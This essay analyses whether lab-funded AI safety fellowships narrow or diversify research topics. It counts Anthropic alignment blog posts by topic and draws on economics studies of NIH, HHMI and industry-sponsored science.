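Fellows who all work on the lab's favourite topic overlap fairly little with its employees, but they make the research as a whole narrower. Moving all of them to the new topic removes the overlap, yet adds less variety by this measure than having them spend only a fifth of their effort on it, because it puts half of all papers on one topic. Reporting only the overlap could therefore give the wrong idea of whether a fellowship widens or narrows the research.

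Neither number reflects a topic's importance. If the fourth topic turned out to be the one that prevents a disaster, the lab would be glad that every fellow had worked on it. The numbers also don't capture new methods and assumptions within an old topic, so the "hot mess" paper would count as one more paper on misalignment.

The size of the programme also matters. If the fellows who divide their work 30/30/20/20 write one paper for every four by employees, the effective number rises only from 2.8 to 3.0.

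Small samples are another problem, because chance alone makes two groups look different. If employees and fellows had identical interests, and each group wrote two papers and tossed a coin to choose between two topics for each paper, their overlap would average only 0.63. A low overlap between a handful of fellows' papers and a handful of in-house ones is therefore weak evidence that the groups' interests differ.

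The effective number also tends to be higher when the list of topics is longer. It is 4.2 for the 80 lab papers from 2022–24, which have 11 possible categories, and 6.1 for the conference papers, which have 17, so the difference doesn't show that the conference papers are more varied.

### Thirteen months of Anthropic's alignment blog

Anthropic's alignment blog would be a good place to try these measures, since fellows and employees both publish there. Counts that leave it out can mislead. One analysis of posts on the labs' main websites found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen steadily up to 2025, but it omitted the alignment blog. After a reader pointed this out, the analyst agreed to add the blog in a new version.

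The blog carried 37 research posts from July 2025 to July 2026, not counting an announcement about the fellowship, according to the index on Anthropic's site in August 2026. The index gives titles and one-line summaries but no authors, so it can be used to count topics roughly but not to count fellows.

The authorship of 12 posts is known in some detail:

- Five have fellows among their authors. They are the July report by Lynch and colleagues, the paper by Li and colleagues, AuditBench, the "hot mess" paper and the study of realism in coding audits.
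- Anthropic credits fellows with three more, namely Petri, SLEIGHT-Bench and the subliminal learning paper.
- Two are uncertain. The replication of the auditing game and the post by Shenoy and colleagues give no affiliations, but Abhay Sheshadri, who was a fellow on AuditBench, is an author of both.
- Two name no fellows. They are *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov and colleagues and a study by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, of a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off.

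That leaves 25 posts unchecked. Fellows worked on at least 8 of the 37 posts (22%), and on as many as 35 (95%) if they worked on all the uncertain and unchecked ones. This range is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its fellowship and similar programmes led to a majority of the alignment team's papers, but also with a much smaller role. The 12 checked posts can't be used to estimate the fellows' share of the other 25, because several of the 12 are well known as fellows' work.

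Even a complete list of authors wouldn't divide neatly into fellows and employees. The study by Roland and colleagues has 11 authors, eight of whom work at AE Studio, another company, so it is neither a fellowship project nor in-house research. One of its two Anthropic authors is Alex Cloud, who studied subliminal learning as a fellow before he joined the staff. Minh Le, who co-wrote the subliminal learning paper with him, also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. Matching names against a list of past fellows would count both the Roland study and *Teaching Claude Why* as fellows' work, but going by current affiliations would count neither.

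Sorting the posts by their summaries gives the following picture:

| Topic | Posts | Known to involve fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and testing models' behaviour | 13 | 4 |
| Training models to behave safely | 5 | 1 |
| Control and monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| How models learn, generalise and fail | 4 | 2 |
| What models believe, know about themselves or hide | 4 | 0 |
| Removing or isolating dangerous knowledge | 3 | 0 |
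| Supervising models more capable than their supervisors | 2 | 0 |
| Teams of AI agents | 1 | 0 |
| Attacks on safety classifiers | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **37** | **8** |

Fellows may have worked on the topics with zeros in the last column, since most of the unchecked posts could involve fellows. The overlap between fellows' and employees' interests can't be calculated from this sample, because only one of the 12 posts, *Teaching Claude Why*, looks like in-house research, and one post can't represent the employees' interests.

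The effective number of topics for the blog as a whole is 5.3. But the auditing posts could just as well be split into two topics, with nine posts about methods and tools and four about what particular models did. That would raise the effective number to 7.4 without any change in the research. Anyone comparing fellows with employees should therefore fix the list of topics before looking at who wrote what.

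None of the 37 summaries mentions medicine, finance, misinformation or copyright. This is expected from a team that studies alignment, and other teams at Anthropic publish elsewhere. But it suggests that fellows who publish on this blog are not filling the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found.

The blog covers several topics that were rare in the labs' earlier research. Four posts are about control and monitoring, and one tests whether teams of AI agents behave worse than single agents. At least five use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, mostly to test ways of catching them. The tracker's makers found the same number at three conferences over eight years, but they counted only papers with model organisms as their main topic, so the comparison favors the blog. Fellows helped write AuditBench, one of the five, and probably also the replication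 of the auditing game. They contributed to the topic's growth at Anthropic but did not start it.

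## What studies of sponsored research in other fields predict

Anthropic's first fellows started in March 2025, so nobody can yet know how a lab-funded fellowship affects researchers' choice of topics over a decade. Economists have studied similar choices in biology and medicine for much longer, asking when a funder should pick the project, how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subjects, and what scientists do when a funder mostly leaves them alone.

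### When a funder should choose the project

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, distinguish universities from companies by who controls the research. In their model, a university commits to letting scientists choose their own projects and methods. A company can't credibly promise this, because its owner can always redirect the work later.

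In the model, a line of research has k stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which moves the idea forward with probability p, or an alternative approach, which never does. Scientists prefer the practical approach with probability α, but they learn which approach they prefer only after seeing the idea. Taking the approach they like less costs them z, measured in money.

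A free scientist will work for a basic wage, R. A scientist whose employer will insist on the practical approach wants extra pay for the chance of disliking it, and so costs R + (1 − α)z. With one scientist at the last stage, the expected payoffs are:

directed = pV − R − (1 − α)z

free = αpV − R

Directing the scientist is better when pV is greater than z. The probability α doesn't affect this comparison because direction helps or hurts only when the scientist would have preferred the alternative.

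At earlier stages, the value of reaching the next stage takes the place of V. Suppose a line has four stages and a product worth $16 million, with p and α both 0.5. If R is $100,000 and z is $1 million, a free scientist costs $100,000 and a directed one $600,000. Working backwards from the last stage gives these values, in millions of dollars:

| Stage | Value if this stage succeeds | Expected payoff, directed | Expected payoff, free |
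|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.00 | 7.40 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 7.40 | 3.10 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.13 | 0.14 |

At the last stage, a scientist who is free to choose projects might work on something else when $16 million is within reach, so it is worth paying higher wages for control. At the first stage, success is worth so little that the extra wages cost more than the control brings in. A company would lose money on this stage, so the research only starts if someone is willing to let the scientist choose what to work on.

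These numbers are invented and exaggerate the difference in pay. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from job offers to new biology PhDs that suggest a gap of 20–30% of salary. They think this understates the value of freedom, since some scientists wouldn't work for a company at any salary.

They also give an example with eight stages, where each stage has as many scientists as are worth paying for. The best plan leaves the first three stages to academia. If a company takes over after the first stage instead, the chance of getting a product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because scientists then cost more and the company hires only about two for the second stage.

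Up to this point, the alternative approach is useless. The model becomes more relevant to diversification when that approach can also start new lines of research. Direction then has to satisfy a harder condition:

p × (value of reaching the next stage) > z + (expected value of the new lines)

In the four-stage example, direction is slightly better than freedom at stage 2, where the left-hand side is $1.55 million and z is $1 million. Freedom would be better there too if a scientist who took the alternative approach would open up new lines of research worth more than $550,000 on average. In the model, a company ignores these new lines because they are so far from paying off that it would lose money on them at the wages it pays. Aghion and colleagues mention a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business, but they call this evidence suggestive rather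 than a sharp test.

Safety research doesn't yield a product to sell, but V could stand for whatever a lab hopes to gain from it, such as a safeguard it can use. A direct grant or a pooled fund resembles the model's university, since no lab mentor redirects the work each week. A lab-funded fellowship is closer to the model's company, though fellows choose among several mentors' ideas and so have a better chance of finding one they like. That choice makes direction easier for fellows to accept, while the lab keeps most of its control.

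The argument for directing research is weaker in alignment than in drug development. In the theoretical model, the owner knows which approach is practical, but OpenAI itself says that nobody knows which approaches to alignment will last. A mentor can see what would help the team's current project, but that may not be what would prevent a disaster. It is more reasonable to assume the owner has this knowledge when the research is close to use, such as blocking jailbreaks in a released AI model.

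The model is also a reason not to expect too much from letting researchers choose their own work. It assumes that all scientists at a given stage prefer the same approach, because most people find the same kinds of research more enjoyable, though according to the paper any positive correlation between their preferences would be enough. If most machine-learning researchers enjoy interpretability, giving them all freedom will mainly produce more interpretability research. That fits the count of conference papers, in which interpretability was the largest topic even though labs had no part in most of the research.

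### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that doesn't assign projects can still offer money for particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how biomedical scientists respond to such offers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets aside money for calls on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. These calls were typically worth $2–3 million each (Myers, 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

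He measured how far each call was from each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents:

similarity(a, b) = Σ wⱼₐ × wⱼᵦ

The weight w of topic j is higher if the document mentions the topic often and few other documents mention it. Other things being equal, sharing a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score.

He then looked at who applied, using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The average chance of applying was around 1 in 1,800. Both money and similarity raised that chance, but similarity had a much larger effect. In most of the checks in Myers's online appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity had three to nine times the effect of an increase of one standard deviation in money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that the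 effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

From these choices, Myers estimated that scientists would accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work in return for a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the amount as an extra $1 million a year.

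One standard deviation is a small change. The appendix gives the example of a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. It uses three published papers to illustrate an average next project, one that is a standard deviation closer to the researcher's earlier work, and one that is a standard deviation further away. The papers, which would all look like virology to an outsider, are about a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, and a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

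Myers also compared winning and losing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the call had asked for. Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years. A funder can evidently get the research it asks for, but a single grant may not keep the scientist in the field.

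Targeted calls may still be worth the money. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. NIH staff also told him that they used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency had no active grants. A funder can therefore use its control over topics to diversify research, as UK AISI tried to do when it looked for underrated areas of alignment. A lab that writes a call around its own priorities uses that control to extend its own agenda.

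Switching topics is probably easier for most fellows than for the scientists Myers studied. Many fellows are newcomers with no established research topic to leave, and they don't have to replace pieces of biology equipment that can cost over $100,000 each. Myers's scientists could also apply for ordinary NIH grants to continue their own work, whereas a newcomer to AI safety has fewer alternatives. Anthropic spends roughly $375,000 per fellow at an annual rate, which seems to be enough to fill its places with people who will work on its questions.

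But fellows may also apply because they already like those questions. If similarity matters as much in AI safety as it did at the NIH, a published list of topics has much of its effect by influencing who applies. An economist who sees interpretability and model organisms on the list may never apply, and so would not appear among the lab's rejected applicants.

Established researchers find it hard to switch topics, which could help diversification. A physicist or an economist who applies to an alignment fund is likely to propose a project close to their earlier work. Eva Silverstein, for instance, is using her Alignment Project grant to study a training method she had already helped to develop. The fund's average grant might not move such researchers far from their earlier topics, but those topics are already far from the labs', so a small shift can be enough for their work to add something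 new.

Grant recipients may only relabel work they were already doing. A project can differ greatly from the labs' research without addressing any real problem in AI safety, so that difference alone is a poor measure of the project's value.

### Backing people or backing projects

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two ways of funding established biologists. The NIH's standard grant pays for a specific project with defined results, usually lasts three to five years, and is hard to renew if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, chooses "people, not projects". Its usual first term is five years, its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

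The study starts with Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the resulting work. One success is little evidence of how often such risks succeed, so the researchers studied a larger group.

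The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still relied largely on NIH funding. Removing people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. The study gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

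| Outcome | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's previous worst | 35% more |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison of the two groups after appointment. The appointed scientists produced more flops as well as more hits, which suggests that they took bigger risks. If the committee had merely picked future stars, they should not have produced more flops.

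They also changed topics more than the prize winners did. Their later papers overlapped about 10% less in topic with their earlier ones, and a wider range of journals cited the later papers. When they also applied to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores.

HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its committee may be good at spotting people who are about to branch out. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than the comparison group. The study can't separate the effect of freedom from those of long terms, tolerance of failure or good feedback, because HHMI offered all of these together. Azoulay and colleagues say they are not criticising the NIH, since it isn't clear that HHMI's approach would work for a much larger group.

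Anthropic's fellowship looks a little like HHMI's programme because it also selects people before projects. But an HHMI scientist has five years in which to drop one idea and start another, while most fellows have about four months for a project that a mentor proposed. The two groups of biologists had similar output for roughly the first three years, and the HHMI scientists only pulled ahead after four or five. If the benefits of exploring unfamiliar research take anything like that long to appear, a fellowship ends well before they do.

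AI research moves faster than biology, so the delay might be much shorter. The "hot mess" paper came out of a short programme, although its fellows saved time by starting from their senior author's existing theory.

It's also unclear whether newcomers would use five years of freedom well. HHMI chose people who had already run research groups and published important papers without their former supervisors. Someone new to machine learning might spend the first year repeating known mistakes. In the theory behind the study, quick, informative feedback makes exploration easier because people waste less time on ideas that don't work. A fellow who sees a mentor every week gets far more feedback than most grantees. Mentoring could therefore encourage exploration if the mentor mainly points out what has failed and leaves the next step to the fellow, but it could discourage exploration if the mentor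 uses the meetings to bring the project back to the original plan.

### Why findings need separate evidence

Myers measured which topics scientists chose and how much they published, and Azoulay and colleagues measured novelty and citations. These measures don't show whether sponsorship makes researchers reach conclusions more favorable to the sponsor. Aghion's model doesn't address this either, because the owner decides which approach a scientist takes, but nobody misreports whether it worked.

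Lab funding differs from Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research in a way that favours the labs. A drinks company gains little from learning that sugar is harmful, because it can't easily take the sugar out of its main product. A lab can often change how it trains its models, as Anthropic did after the blackmail study. Labs therefore have reason to want outsiders to find faults that training can fix, at least if they hear about them early enough.

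It would be harder for a lab to welcome a finding that no known training method removes a dangerous behaviour, or that a safeguard the company relies on to justify a release doesn't work. Such a result might still help the lab's safety team, but it would strengthen the case for delaying a product. If lab money does affect findings, the effect should be larger for these results than for faults that a lab can fix in a few weeks. A fair test would have to compare lab-funded and independent studies of the same safeguard. Otherwise, lab-funded researchers may look lenient only because they study easier problems.

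### Predictions that researchers could check

**Pooled funds should support work further from the labs' topics than fellowships do.** Applicants to a pooled fund propose what they already know how to do, and they don't need a lab mentor's approval. Researchers could test this by scoring how similar each project's abstract is to the papers its backing labs published in the two years before the call, with an algorithm like Myers's. Projects funded by the Alignment Project should be less similar to those papers than projects from Anthropic's or OpenAI's fellowship.

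That result could depend more on who applies than on who awards the grants, because the Alignment Project recruited economists, physicists and mathematicians. A stricter test would look only at machine-learning researchers. The Tübingen grant on test awareness suggests that some of them choose topics close to the labs' even when no lab selects the projects. If machine-learning researchers with pooled funding work on topics at least as close to the labs' as fellows do, the fund's choice of disciplines matters more than its independence.

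**Fellows with an earlier research career should drift back to it, while newcomers should stay with their fellowship topics.** The effect of NIH calls faded after four to five years, perhaps because scientists could return to their old expertise. Fellows with no research topic before the programme have nothing comparable to return to. The first cohort reaches the five-year mark in March 2030, but it was small, so a useful comparison would also need later cohorts. If newcomers left their fellowship topics as quickly as experienced researchers did, a lab's influence on the field would be more temporary than its critics fear.

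**Longer and more secure terms should produce more failures as well as more successes.** A programme could test this by drawing lots for longer terms among fellows it would be happy to keep. Comparing MATS fellows who stayed for an extra year with those who left wouldn't test it, because fellows need their mentor's endorsement to stay. Evidence from HHMI suggests that fellows who drew longer terms would publish more uncited papers and more highly cited ones. If only the successes increased, the extra time would probably be helping fellows finish ordinary projects rather than encouraging them to take risks.

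**One model implies that mentors will give fellows less freedom on topics closer to commercial use.** Aghion and colleagues extend their model to companies in which the boss must spend effort learning about a project before directing it. That effort is more worthwhile when the payoff is near, so bosses take more control as a project advances. If the same holds in AI labs, a fellow working on a safeguard for the next release will find more of the project decided in advance than a fellow working on AI welfare. A short survey could test this by asking fellows which decisions their mentor had already made when they joined. It would also need to ask about the mentor's experience, because mentors who know a topic very well may direct it more closely, whatever its commercial use.

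**Letting fellows pitch their own projects should widen the range of topics only if their interests differ.** Fellows in MATS's Anthropic Stream can already choose a mentor's idea or pitch their own. Researchers could compare the effective number of topics among mentors' ideas and fellows' pitches, using samples of equal size because larger samples tend to include more topics. If the fellows' pitches were just as concentrated, more freedom would do little to diversify the research, and a programme would have to recruit people with different interests.
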